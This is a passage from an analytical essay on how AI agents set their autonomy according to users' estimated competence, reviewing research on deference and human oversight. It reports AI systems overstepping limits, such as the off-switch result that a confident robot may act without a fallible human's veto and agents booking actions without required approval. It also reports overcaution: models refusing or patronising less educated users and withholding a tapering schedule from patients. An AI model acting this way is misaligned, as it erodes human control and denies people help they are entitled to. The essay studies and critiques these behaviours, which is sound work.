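Now the agent consults only the middle group. It skips the least able users because they would miss the error, and the most able because they could easily fix it later. The numbers are invented, but the change in the assumption is modest and plausible, and it means the agent no longer consults experts.

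The formula also assumes that users never reject a good plan. If a user rejects one good plan in ten, and each of those rejections loses the job's value of 1, asking reduces the expected value by another 0.09 and the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.58.

For the accountant, using a single value of c is the bigger problem. She might catch 90% of the mistakes in a rule for matching invoices but only 5% of those in the Python that implements it. With L fixed at 4, asking about the rule gains 0.25 and asking about the code loses 0.175, so the agent should ask only about the rule. If three quarters of its possible questions concern code, her average c is about 0.26. An agent that uses this average will ask her nothing, not even the questions that only she can answer.

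### Deferring to someone who may be wrong

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), an AI safety paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, studies a starker form of the same trade-off, in which the human can switch the machine off. It describes a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human but which is uncertain how much she would value a proposed action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or announce the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it.

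If the human is rational, meaning that she blocks the action exactly when it would be bad for her, the robot never loses by waiting for her decision. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because she will allow it only if it is good. This advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If the robot is completely certain, waiting is optimal only if she is perfectly rational, because she could change its choice only by making a mistake.

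Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then let the human err, with the probability that she allows an action worth U given by

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

The larger β is, the more random her decisions. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that an action is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and −4 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average. Waiting for her decision is worth 0.9 if she judges perfectly and about 0.65 if β is 1, so the robot should wait. If β is 4, waiting is worth about 0.40, and a robot that cares only about her welfare should go ahead without her.

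Their example of a poor judge is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who nobody would want to have an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reworks the model and reaches the same conclusion: a robot that is too certain of what the human wants, and knows she is irrational, has less reason to let her switch it off.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) extended the question from a single veto to a series of orders. The robot does not know what the human values but can learn from each order, and it may obey or do something else. They proved that a robot that makes the best use of this evidence never does worse, on average, than one that simply obeys. It always obeys only if the human is perfectly rational. The worse her orders are, the larger its advantage in the long run. In their simulations, though, the advantage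 took longer to develop with an erratic human, because her orders were noisier evidence of what she wanted.

An assistant's reason to defer therefore weakens as it judges the human less rational. But these proofs assume that the robot has a correct model of her, and Milli and colleagues found that a robot with a wrong model can do worse than one that always obeys. A robot whose model leaves out something she cares about obeys her less than it should. Suppose the accountant orders the agent to keep a second log of every match because her auditor wants one, but the agent's model of her preferences covers only speed, accuracy and simplicity. No weighting of those three makes the second log a good idea, so the agent treats the order as a mistake. A robot whose model includes irrelevant extra features obeys more often and still does better than one that always obeys, so Milli and colleagues recommend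 the more complex model.

They also found a way to make the robot less sensitive to errors about her competence. If it acts on the preferences that make her orders most probable, ignoring prior expectations, a wrong figure for her rationality does not change what it does. The error only scales its estimate of her preferences up or down and leaves their order intact. Such a robot should also nearly always obey her first order, so if it is about to refuse that order, something is probably missing from its model. The theoretically optimal robot lacks this protection. Overall, they advise letting machines decide when to obey, but erring towards obedience while the models are imperfect.

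A more basic objection would remain even with better models. In these theories, a human gets to decide because her decisions carry information about what is good for her, so she gets less say as that information gets worse. But most people think an adult may decide matters that are hers even when someone else would decide better. The accountant is responsible for her firm's books. If she wants discrepancies over fifty pounds sent to a partner, the agent may tell her that this will give the partner too much to review. Her poor grasp of Python doesn't give it the authority to change the limit, and a poor grasp of discrepancies wouldn't either.

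A defender of the theory can reply that her wish to decide is one of her preferences, so the robot should weigh it before acting without her. That helps in practice, but it makes her right to decide one more quantity for the robot to estimate, and a robot that is confident she would mind only a little could still overrule her. Competence does matter, as the toddler shows, but a more natural view treats it as a threshold. Below some level of understanding another person decides, and above it everyone has the same right to decide, however skilled they are. A rule that reduces a user's say a little for every drop in her estimated ability does not fit that view.

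### Compensating and restricting rules

When a system judges the user less able, it does more on its own under a compensating rule and less under a restricting rule. Both rules are common proposals and are defended as serving the user's interests.

Compensation is the usual approach in assistive robotics. Nejati Javaremi and Argall propose treating jerky movements, frequent commands and repeated mode switches as cues for a robot arm to increase or change its help. The case for this is strong because the user has already decided what to do, such as pick up a particular box of cereal, and needs help doing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that their argument about the toddler would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, whose judgement is intact. Even so, Nejati Javaremi and Argall cite earlier research in which wheelchair users with spinal cord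 injuries wanted to keep as much control as they could.

The argument from robotics only partly applies to coding agents, because a coding agent that compensates takes over decisions as well as execution. The argument holds for the accountant's Python, where she has no view to express, but not for her matching rules.

The case for restriction is strongest when errors are serious. In the check-in example, the agent always did the job, because even acting alone was worth 0.5 on average. If the loss from an uncaught error rises from 4 to 20, acting alone is worth −1.1, and asking is better than doing nothing only if the user would catch at least 62% of errors. The agent should then ask and proceed if the user is able enough, and otherwise leave the job undone or take it to somebody else. Under the same formula, the agent should therefore compensate for a less able user when stakes are low and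 restrict what it does when they are high, which is one reason to set autonomy by risk.

In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) built a simulated agent that learns how reliable an adviser is. The agent chases a target it can't see across a grid, and it can ask the adviser for a suggestion at any point, but each request carries a penalty. It starts out unsure whether the suggestions are random, nearly perfect or something in between, and updates its estimate as they arrive.

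| Adviser's quality (0 is random) | Requests for advice per chase |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 5.29 |
| 2 | 4.53 |
| 5 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 3.01 |

The agent soon gave up on a random adviser, consulted a weak one most, and needed fewer suggestions from better ones because each was worth more. An agent that wrongly assumed a random adviser was good asked more than 21 times per chase and did much worse than an agent with no adviser. In this setting, then, the agent was right to compensate for an incompetent adviser. On a rock-sampling task, where asking a question carried the same penalty as a sensor reading, the agent never consulted even an adviser who was almost always right, because its initial doubts made the first question seem not worth asking. Asmar and Kochenderfer's advisers were programs, so these results don't show how people would react to being consulted or ignored.

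Current coding agents don't explicitly follow either rule. Anthropic's agent took more actions per prompt for experts than for novices, a gap that is consistent with restriction but has other likely causes.

### Twenty professionals and a hidden error

The disagreement between the two rules depends largely on what less able users do when an agent leaves them in charge. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, by Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (October 2026), reported on 20 employees of a large technology company: five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. All had 30 minutes to do the same data-science task with the same coding agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ma and colleagues classed eight as experts and twelve as novices, based on the participants' self-reported data-science experience.

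The task came from a real hiring assessment. Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using data that do not record who left, as the instructions pointed out. Left to itself, the agent invented a label, for example by marking employees with certain working patterns as leavers, and then used the same patterns to predict it. The model's accuracy was about 90% or higher, but this only reflected how well it reproduced the agent's own definition. This mistake is a form of label leakage.

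Ma and colleagues rated how much of the work each person kept, from 1 (the agent ran everything) to 5 (the person was fully involved). People who stayed more involved finished less of the task (a rank correlation of −0.59 between involvement and completeness) but understood more of what they had produced (+0.73). Two novice designers handed in notebooks with every required part but could answer none of the questions about them. One expert data scientist answered all the questions but completed only an eighth of the notebook. The time limit probably sharpened the trade-off, since time spent understanding the data left less time to produce output.

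Fifteen people got as far as building a model, and eleven of the models contained the leak. None of the eleven people who built them noticed it. They were seven of the nine novices (78%) and four of the six experts (67%). The groups are too small to establish a difference, since one more expert missing the leak would have made the experts' rate higher than the novices'. However, the only two people who noticed the leak or deliberately avoided it were both experts and data scientists, and experts also scored higher on understanding (51% against 22%).

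Even if experts catch a third of such errors, as these numbers suggest, their c is below the threshold of 0.4 in the check-in example. An agent that assumed they would catch most errors would waste questions on them. The type of error seems to matter at least as much as the person. In a separate exercise without AI, participants reviewed a flawed plan and a flawed analysis. Most of the mistakes that appeared openly in the text were caught by more than half of the participants, but almost nobody caught the ones that required checking a claim against the underlying numbers.

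Before starting, people rated how involved they usually are when they delegate, using the same five-point scale, and these ratings were only weakly related to their involvement in the task. Seven of the twelve novices were less involved than they had rated themselves, and none was more involved. On average, novices overstated their involvement by about one level, while experts were close to accurate. The comparison is imperfect because the ratings referred to everyday work and the task was unfamiliar. Still, a novice who is asked at the outset how closely she wants to supervise an agent may end up supervising it less closely than she said.

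Ma and colleagues conclude that tools should infer users' expertise from their behaviour and encourage novices who delegate too much to do more checking. They call for smaller steps, mandatory check-ins, and automatic checks that don't rely on the user to audit the result. This is a restricting rule, and their own sessions give some reason to doubt that the check-ins would help. One novice read the agent's output carefully but said she couldn't really pick out issues. Another spent the whole session asking good questions, built almost nothing, and could not recall the details afterwards. The agent was in effect consulting both of them, and neither could use this to improve the work. The automatic checks would also have to be better than those in the study, where two novices had the agent review its own work and the leak remained both times.

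The study was also small, came from a single company and used a single task, and Ma and colleagues describe its findings as hypotheses for larger studies. Because the agent behaved the same way with everyone, the study did not test whether novices do better with an agent that adapts to them by acting more or less autonomously.

### What an answer is worth

Both rules base how often the agent asks on the user. Value-of-information methods, which Horvitz and colleagues used for questions in Lumière, instead estimate how much the answer to a question would improve the agent's next action.

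In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) present REVOIR, a system that uses a language model to decide whether to ask the user a question or act immediately. After each message, it lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. For each possible question, it simulates the user's answer under each interpretation, revises the weights, and scores the best action it could then take. It asks only if the expected score, minus a penalty for the effort of reading and answering, is higher than the score for acting immediately.

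Many earlier methods have the agent ask the questions that most reduce its uncertainty until that uncertainty is low enough, even if the answers would not change what the agent does.

On a test of household planning, REVOIR's plans satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about six percentage points higher than a version that always asked, so the extra questions did not improve the results. General-purpose reasoning models did worse, and they asked fewer questions the more they reasoned.

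When users could easily correct the agent after it acted, REVOIR often calculated that asking first would gain nothing, because the correction would supply the same information. This reasoning is sound for users who notice what needs correcting. The simulated users in these tests were language models that had exact goals and checked the answer against them, so the experiments provide little evidence about users who would miss a mistake.

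The agent can safely guess at the layout of the accountant's summary, because she can complain if it is wrong. But a wrong guess about transfers that cover several invoices might go unnoticed in the code for months. The agent should ask about those transfers in advance because she would not catch the mistake afterwards, and it should ask in terms of invoices and bank transfers so that she can give a useful answer. Here, a competence estimate is more useful for predicting which questions she can answer and which mistakes she would notice than for setting a single level of autonomy.

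## What misjudging the user costs and why the error persists

A system can underestimate or overestimate its user's competence, and the two mistakes harm the user in different ways. If the accountant's agent underestimates her, it settles questions that she would have answered better. If it overestimates her, it asks her to judge things she doesn't know enough about, and may then treat her approval as a safeguard.

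### The price of each mistake

In the check-in example from the previous section, the agent's plan is right nine times in ten, an uncaught error is a loss of 4, and each check-in takes time and attention worth 0.2. Over a hundred decisions, the agent makes ten errors. An able user who catches nine of them turns nine losses of 4 into gains of 1, an improvement of 45, or 25 after subtracting 20 for the check-ins. If the agent believes she would catch only two, it stops asking, and she loses that 25, or 0.25 per decision. Now suppose the agent believes a user would catch nine errors when she would catch only two. It consults her, but her catches are worth only 10 and the check-ins still take 20, so she loses 0.10 per decision.

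Underestimating is two and a half times as expensive here, but only because of the numbers I chose for the example.

The agent should consult users who catch more than 40% of errors, and misjudging a user does more harm the further their catch rate is from 40%. Misjudging someone who catches 90% of errors is therefore worse than misjudging someone who catches 20%, but modest changes to the assumptions reverse that order.

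| Assumption | Cost of taking an able user (0.9) for a weak one (0.2) | Cost of taking a weak user (0.2) for an able one (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| A check-in costs 0.3 instead of 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Users also reject one good plan in ten | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| An uncaught error costs 20 instead of 4 | 0.59 | 0.88 |

In the last row, the agent should do the job only if somebody reliable checks it. An agent that underestimates the user skips a job she could have supervised, while one that overestimates her goes ahead and relies on a check that doesn't work. This is the only row in which the user ends up worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

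Under other assumptions, misjudging the user does no harm. If able users can easily repair the damage from an error, as in the second version of the example, the agent should leave both the weakest and the ablest users alone, so mistaking one for the other changes nothing. With the original penalties, an agent whose plans are right more than 96% of the time should not consult even a perfect checker. Underestimating the user is the worse mistake when questions are little trouble and errors are bearable, and overestimating is worse when errors are serious.

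### Mismatch in real conversations

Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, examined 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. GPT-4 Turbo read the user's half of each conversation and rated the user's expertise in the topic on five levels, from novice to expert. It then read only the assistant's half and inferred how much expertise the replies assumed. Comparing the two ratings shows whether the assistant's replies assumed too much expertise or too little.

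The assistant overestimated the user's expertise in 57.4% of conversations and underestimated it in 4.23%. The second figure is low partly because GPT-4 Turbo rated 63.9% of the users as novices, the lowest level, so the assistant could not underestimate them. It underestimated about 12% of the other users.

A language model also scored each user's satisfaction from the transcript, on a scale from −100 to 100. Satisfaction was lower where the replies underestimated the user, though this accounted for only about 3% of the variation. The correlation between underestimation and satisfaction was −0.15 for complex tasks, such as analysing or creating something, and 0.02 for simple ones, such as looking up a fact. Palta and colleagues found a stronger pattern when they compared the user's expertise with the expertise the assistant displayed. On complex tasks, satisfaction fell as the user's expertise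 increasingly exceeded the assistant's (−0.29), but on simple tasks it hardly changed (−0.04).

This fits the idea that underestimating people annoys them when the work is demanding, but the data are correlational, as Palta and colleagues point out. A weak reply to a hard question can look elementary and disappoint the user even when the assistant has judged her ability correctly. Part of the pattern could also come from the assistant handling one subject badly, since conversations about mathematics and logic had an average satisfaction score of −11, while every other topic had a positive average. The expertise ratings are also rough. Human readers agreed with them at least 70% of the time, but on a three-level scale, because they found five levels too hard to tell apart.

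Satisfaction is an especially poor measure of the harm from overestimating a user. Someone who gets an answer too advanced for her may be quite pleased with it, and the harm comes later, when she acts on something she could not check. The harm behind the 57.4% may therefore be greater than the satisfaction scores suggest.

### Who gets underestimated

Some people are more likely to be underestimated than others. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and that year's Claude Opus multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country. Of the questions, 817 concerned common misconceptions and 1,000 came from science exams.

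All three models answered the misconception questions significantly less accurately for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when they saw no biography. The differences were smaller on the science questions, where the clearest drop was in Claude's answers to less educated users. Accuracy fell most for people who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Claude also refused almost 11% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when it saw no biography. The other two models showed no such increase.

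Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals by hand and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated ones. Some imitated broken English, and one explained that the terminology seemed outside the user's "life experiences in your small village". The 43.74% covers refusals only. If it held for the group that Claude refused most, about one in twenty of all replies to that group would contain such language. Language models wrote most of the biographies, and the researchers concede that these were caricatures that may have exaggerated the effect.

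Later models do better on some of this. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, tested six models on factual questions preceded by a description of the asker. When the description had nothing to do with the question, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 40% to 18%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 53% to 44%. On trivia, Claude 3 Sonnet dropped from 88% to 60%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed. Claude 3 Sonnet also lectured people described as credulous, which the newer model did much less. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet still got fewer graduate-level science questions right for someone described as a beginning reader (49%) than with no description (55%).

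The studies from 2026 mostly measure how much a model tells people, and they still find differences. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues asked six commercial models how to quit smoking, posing as twelve invented people. All six models sent novices to a doctor or other authority more often than experts. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 69% of replies to novices and 26% of replies to experts. Yet five of the six gave self-described experts fewer facts than novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned an average of 4.17 of seven basic facts to novices and 2.74 to experts. It gave one expert, a lung specialist who smoked in secret, only two of the seven, and wrote about the shame felt by healthcare workers who smoke. A lung specialist would surely know that drugs for quitting exist, but may never have looked into taking one. The invented experts and novices also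 differed in occupation and smoking history, so expertise may not be the whole explanation.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) posed 22 clinical cases to AI models, each once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's consultation. In one case, the patient has ten days of the tranquilliser alprazolam left and nobody to renew the prescription. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a tapering schedule in all five graded replies, but gave a psychiatrist one in all five. The five models that could be compared all left out more in replies to patients, by an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 4. When a different model did the scoring, the average gap fell to 0.22, and the gap for Claude Opus nearly vanished. The two versions of each case also differed in wording and in at least one clinical detail.

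Other results point to smaller effects or none. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) found that five open-weight models gave self-described physicians and researchers as many safety warnings as anyone else. Any stated identity, lay or expert, made answers about 45% longer. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 open-weight models on writing requests in more and less fluent English. Improving one aspect of a request, such as vocabulary or organisation, by one point on a four-point scale raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. In *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), four models gave more complex explanations to students with high-income profiles than to students with low-income ones, in both India and the United States. None of these studies repeated the biography test, so it is unclear whether the accuracy gap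 between educated and uneducated users has closed.

All of this work tests the answers that models give, not how often an agent checks in or how much it does by itself. It still matters for autonomy because an agent that estimates competence from a conversation sees the same cues: fluency, education, stated occupation and signs of income. These cues are weak evidence of whether someone can spot a wrong matching rule. If the accountant writes in her second language, an agent that reads hesitant English as low ability will consult her less under a compensating rule and refuse her more under a restricting one. Such misjudgements also recur, because her English is the same in every session.

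### An agent that stops asking

More experience with a user often can't correct a bad estimate, because the estimate determines what the agent gets to see. Suppose the agent thinks the accountant equally likely to catch 90% of errors or 20% of them. Her expected catch rate is 55%, which is above the threshold of 40%, so the agent consults her. She actually catches 90%, but the first time a plan is wrong she happens to miss the error, and it comes to light at month-end. A weak user is eight times as likely to miss an error, so the probability that she is able drops from one half to one ninth, and her expected catch rate drops to about 28%. The agent stops consulting her, so she has no further chance to catch an error and the estimate stays where it is.

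An overestimate of the user's ability is easier to correct than an underestimate, which can last even when every error is found. If the agent starts out 90% sure that a weak user is able, its confidence falls to about 12% after she misses two errors in a row, and it stops consulting her. This works only if the errors surface. When they stay hidden, the agent cannot tell her approval of a bad plan from her approval of a good one, so it goes on trusting her judgement.

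Asmar and Kochenderfer's simulated agent had the same problem when it never consulted its reliable adviser. Restrictive rules cause a similar problem, because a user whom the agent refuses never gets to show that she could have supervised the work. She may still edit the code or complain without being asked, but she can't dispute the agent's estimate of her ability if she never sees it.

The agent could occasionally consult the user even when it estimates that doing so isn't worthwhile. If it did so at every tenth decision, a weak user would lose only about 0.01 per decision on average. But since nine plans in ten are right, only about one decision in a hundred would test whether she can catch an error. An agent whose plans are right 98% of the time would get such a test only about once in five hundred decisions, so better agents learn about their users more slowly this way. It's quicker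 to ask about things the user knows and the agent doesn't, such as when one payment may settle several invoices, because her answer is informative whether or not the plan was wrong.

### Performing for the measure

Users also change their behaviour once they know what a system rewards. In September 2021 Tesla began scoring its customers' driving to decide who could try the beta version of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software. The Safety Score ran from 0 to 100 and was based on forward-collision warnings, hard braking, sharp turns, following too closely, and times Autopilot switched off because the driver was inattentive. The first large release, that October, went to about a thousand owners with perfect scores. This was a restricting rule, which gave more automation to drivers who scored as safer.

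The score did not measure whether someone could supervise automated steering, and drivers could raise it without becoming safer. Braking hard for a light that had just turned yellow lowered the score, while driving through it did not, and owners complained about this online. These complaints don't show how many people changed their driving, or whether the score still excluded some reckless drivers. But data from people who drove with the score in mind reflected how well they could keep it up, so more miles of such driving would not have improved the estimate of their ability to supervise.

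Conversations offer similar opportunities. A patient who can't get a tapering schedule from a chatbot can ask again while claiming to be a psychiatrist, and *IatroBench* suggests that this would sometimes work. The smoking study suggests that claiming expertise can also backfire, because the chatbot may leave out the basic facts the user wanted. Yousefi and colleagues note that this undercuts the usual advice to tell a chatbot about yourself.

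For coding agents, approval is the easiest measure to game. An agent like Hedwig checks in less often as approvals accumulate, so a busy user has a reason to approve without reading. Even if she doesn't intend to mislead the agent, it ends up with a long record of agreement and no evidence that she looked at anything.

### Help that replaces practice

A system that underestimates a user can also make its estimate come true. If it does the difficult part for her, she gets less practice at it, and her ability may fall to match the estimate.

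Rehabilitation robotics has studied this problem closely because its aim is for patients to eventually manage without help. Early robots moved a patient's limb along a recorded or calculated path. *Task-Based Hybrid Shared Control for Training Through Forceful Interaction* (Fitzsimons, Kalinowska and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence that such guidance can interfere with learning or lead to "slacking", in which patients let the robot do the work. People learn a movement partly by producing and correcting it, so they learn less when the robot moves the limb for them. Assist-as-needed training tries to prevent this by giving only as much help as the patient needs at the time. Some versions reduce the robot's force as performance improves, others reduce it over time, and others apply it only when the limb strays too far from the path. Results from these methods have been mixed.

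Giving too little help is also a mistake. Guidance works best for people who are badly impaired or face a task well beyond their skill. Robots that exaggerate errors to make them easier to feel can speed up learning, but mainly for people who are no longer novices. A robot that misjudges a patient's skill in either direction may therefore choose a method that teaches her less.

Assistance also makes a user's ability harder to judge. In one of the experiments by Fitzsimons and colleagues, people balanced a simulated pendulum in 79% of trials with a robot's help and in 35% without it. A system that judged them by their assisted performance would have overestimated their unassisted success rate by more than a factor of two. A coding agent has the same problem when it infers its user's skill from work that it mostly did itself.

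The evidence from coding is thinner. In Ma and colleagues' sessions, people who did less of the work themselves understood less of the result, but the sessions lasted thirty minutes, too short to show anyone losing a skill. It may not matter if the accountant never learns Python. But if the agent settled the matching rules for a year and she lost track of why an old transfer counted as cleared, nobody else at the firm could catch a mistake.

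### Help that withdraws

The same pendulum experiments give some reason to think that assistance can build skill. Participants moved a robot arm from side to side to swing a simulated pendulum upright and keep it there. At least 60 times a second, the robot checked whether the person's push would help, and cancelled it if it wouldn't. The robot never supplied the right movement, so people could still fail, and they succeeded through their own effort.

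In the first experiment, 28 volunteers did three sets of thirty attempts, and 18 of them had the robot's help in the middle set. Afterwards, without help, the trained group did better than those who had only practised on three of four measures of performance over time. The second experiment tested whether the gain lasted. Twenty people trained with a stricter version of the robot's check, 13 practised alone, and both groups came back about a week later to try without help. The trained group's movements were slightly more accurate (an error of 0.621 against 0.629) and kept the pendulum closer to upright, but they did not get it upright significantly faster or hold it there significantly longer. By the end of the session, the others had caught up.

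Even the small advantage is uncertain, because the tests that found it treated 990 attempts by 33 people as independent, which makes a difference look more certain than it is. When Fitzsimons and colleagues analysed the second session with repeated attempts grouped by person, training had no significant overall effect on any measure. The only remaining advantage was a head start on one measure, which the other group then made up. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence for a gain within a single session than for one that lasts a week. The volunteers were healthy adults learning a game, so it isn't clear how far the result extends to patients.

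The robot in *Online User Assessment for Minimal Intervention During Task-Based Robotic Assistance* (Kalinowska, Fitzsimons and colleagues, 2018) kept no estimate of the person's ability. It evaluated each push separately. Cancelled pushes correlated with poor performance in the same attempt at 0.6 to 0.7, partly because bad pushes make an attempt go badly. They correlated much more weakly with people's starting skill, at −0.14 in the first experiment. A robot that keeps no estimate of its user can't hold on to a wrong one, and it intervenes less as soon as the user improves.

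It can work this way because a computer can calculate whether a push will help bring a pendulum upright. Automatic tests could play a similar role for the accountant's Python. She would try a fix, and the agent would step in only if the tests failed. Her matching rules have no such test, because only she knows which payment belongs to which invoice.

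## Why an unexpected change in autonomy lowers trust

An agent that adjusts to its user will sometimes change its behaviour for a good reason that the user can't see. Suppose that for two weeks the accountant's agent has asked her about every change to the matching rules. She has learned that when the agent is quiet, the rules haven't changed, so she has stopped opening the rules file and spends the time on payroll instead. Then the agent concludes that it knows her preferences well enough to make small rule changes without asking. It may be right, but she still takes its silence to mean that the rules haven't changed.

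The harm comes from the check she no longer makes. Suppose the agent changes ten rules a month, one of them wrongly, and she would catch nine wrong rules in ten. While the agent asks her first, about one wrong rule gets past her every ten months. After the silent switch, one gets past her every month. Had she known about the switch, she could have read the ten changes herself at the end of the month and caught as many errors as before. People plan their attention around what they expect a system to do, so a change they don't know about leaves them watching the wrong things. When she finds a wrong rule, she also learns that her understanding of the agent is out of date, and she has to wonder what else she has wrong about it. This can happen even if she doesn't take the change as a comment on her competence.

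### Surprises in the cockpit

Airline pilots met this problem decades before coding agents existed. An airliner's autoflight system, the software that steers, climbs and descends, has many modes that determine how it flies. It sometimes changes mode by itself because of its internal logic, conditions its sensors detect, or how it interprets the pilot's inputs. An automation surprise, the subject of Sarter, Woods and Billings's *Automation surprises* (1997), occurs when the system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect.

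*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) summarises years of surveys, incident reports, simulator studies and conversations with pilots. Pilots typically asked "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?", and remarked that changes can creep in unless you stare at the system. A surprise starts with a gap between what the crew thinks the automation will do and what it is set to do. Crews generally notice the gap from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from their displays, when it flies past the point where it should have begun to descend or climbs through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover.

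According to Woods and Sarter, the risk is greatest when a system acts without an instruction immediately before, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The accountant's agent meets all three conditions. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper that mentions four airline accidents involving mode problems, traces mode confusion to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how the system behaves in it, and being unable to predict what it will do. Prediction is the hardest of these for the user of an adaptive agent. She could see its current level of autonomy if the screen showed it, but the next change depends on an estimate of her abilities that she can't see.

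Woods and Sarter also found that the burden of dealing with automation tends to peak when people are busiest, because unusual and fast-moving situations require more monitoring and communication. This is a problem for adaptive automation that responds to workload, because it changes when the pilot has the least attention to spare for noticing the change.

Most surprises do no damage because skilled crews work around them, often by using less of the automation. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that their pilots didn't use certain features, and that "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off". This is evidence of reduced reliance, though the research did not measure trust as an attitude. Designers who heard about the surprises sometimes replied that the system had performed as designed and the crew had behaved erratically. The developer of the accountant's agent could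 truthfully reply that the estimate was right and the rule worked, but that would not help her find the wrong matching rule.

### Predictability against accuracy

If surprise is the problem, users might prefer a simple system they can predict to a cleverer one they can't. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, with 23 experienced computer users and a modified version of Microsoft Word. The screen showed participants a button, which they had to find and click, either in its usual place in the menus or on an extra eight-button toolbar. In the predictable version, the toolbar held the buttons the participant had used most recently. In the unpredictable version, its contents changed at random, to imitate an algorithm that nobody could follow. The researchers fixed the sequence so that the toolbar contained the right button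 either 50% or 70% of the time.

| | Random, 50% accurate | Random, 70% accurate | Predictable, 50% accurate | Predictable, 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In control" (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 4.27 | 4.41 | 5.05 |
| "Frustrating" (1 to 7) | 4.23 | 2.55 | 3.50 | 2.73 |
| Used the toolbar when it had the right button | 69% | 89% | 73% | 84% |
| Time for the set of tasks (seconds) | 196 | 176 | 199 | 177 |

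Predictability and accuracy each made people feel more in control, by about one point on average. Only accuracy made them faster or led them to use the toolbar more. Participants found the random but more accurate toolbar more useful and less frustrating than the predictable but less accurate one, although Gajos and colleagues had expected predictability to matter more for satisfaction and use.

This result doesn't show that an agent can change its behaviour in ways users can't follow as long as it is usually right. A wrong guess by the toolbar wasted only a glance, because the ordinary buttons stayed in place and the toolbar never pressed anything. A wrong guess by an agent that edits matching rules can do more harm. The experiment also supports the idea that people use predictions to decide where to look. In a small follow-up with an eye-tracker, participants looked at the toolbar in vain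 41% of the time when it was random and 34% of the time when it was predictable, while looking indiscriminately would have failed 40% of the time. People who understood the toolbar seemed to know when not to look.

### One broken rule in a correct week

Oh and colleagues tested a change in autonomy more directly by keeping an agent's work correct throughout and varying only how far it went without asking. Their 30 participants, 24 students and six working professionals, all used language models regularly. Each read four logs of a simulated week, in which an agent planned study sessions, bought groceries, scheduled deliveries or prepared a workshop, and rated the agent from its user's point of view.

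The user in each log had told the agent how much to do alone. One agent complied all week. Another kept asking for approval after the user had told it to go ahead, a third kept acting without approval when the user had required it, and a fourth complied only some of the time. After days 2, 4 and 7, the participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 and how appropriate it had been for the agent to ask or to act.

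In one log, a user taking a language class gives an agent access to her calendar and tells it to get her confirmation before adding any review session or reminder. On day 2, the agent proposes a 15-minute session and books it after she approves. She repeats the instruction on day 3. On day 4, the agent books a session and a reminder without asking, then tells her. The slot was free, the session covers the right material, and she can delete it at any time.

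Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent stopped following the user's preference, but rose by only 1.27 points when it went back to following it. In the sequence where the agent complied, lapsed and complied again, mean trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the appropriateness of the agent's final action 4.71 out of 5. One participant saw no major harm in the outcome but explained that "my trust declined because it handled things differently from what was requested".

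Some features of the survey probably enlarged the drop in trust. The page included a reminder of participants' earlier trust rating and a question about whether acting without checking had been appropriate. The question drew attention to what the researchers had changed. Participants were also imagining someone else's week. A busy user with a real calendar might not notice the change, or might not mind it.

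The study's other comparisons make it less likely that the rating page produced the effect. When two agents did equally good work, participants chose the one that respected the user's preference 88.3% of the time. They did so about as often when they would have preferred something else (90.6%) as when they agreed with the user (85.7%), so they were judging the agent by the user's instruction rather than their own taste.

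Whether the agent went too far or not far enough made a large difference. Participants also had to choose between an agent that went as far as the user wanted but left something out, and one that did complete work but went too far or not far enough. When the user required approval, 68.3% chose the incomplete work from the agent that asked. When the user had delegated everything, only 15.0% chose the incomplete work from the agent that went ahead. Most people would accept an unnecessary question to get complete work, but not an unauthorised action. Trust still declined over the week in the log where the agent kept asking after the user had told it not to.

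Participants cared about their attention as well as their authority. Only 26.7% of responses accepted correct help that competed with the user's current work for time or computing resources, while 97.8% accepted help the agent had prepared overnight, even though it needed corrections in the morning. Even when daytime help would have taken ten minutes to review and delayed nothing, 64.4% preferred it overnight. One participant who preferred daytime help wanted to be able to correct the agent midway.

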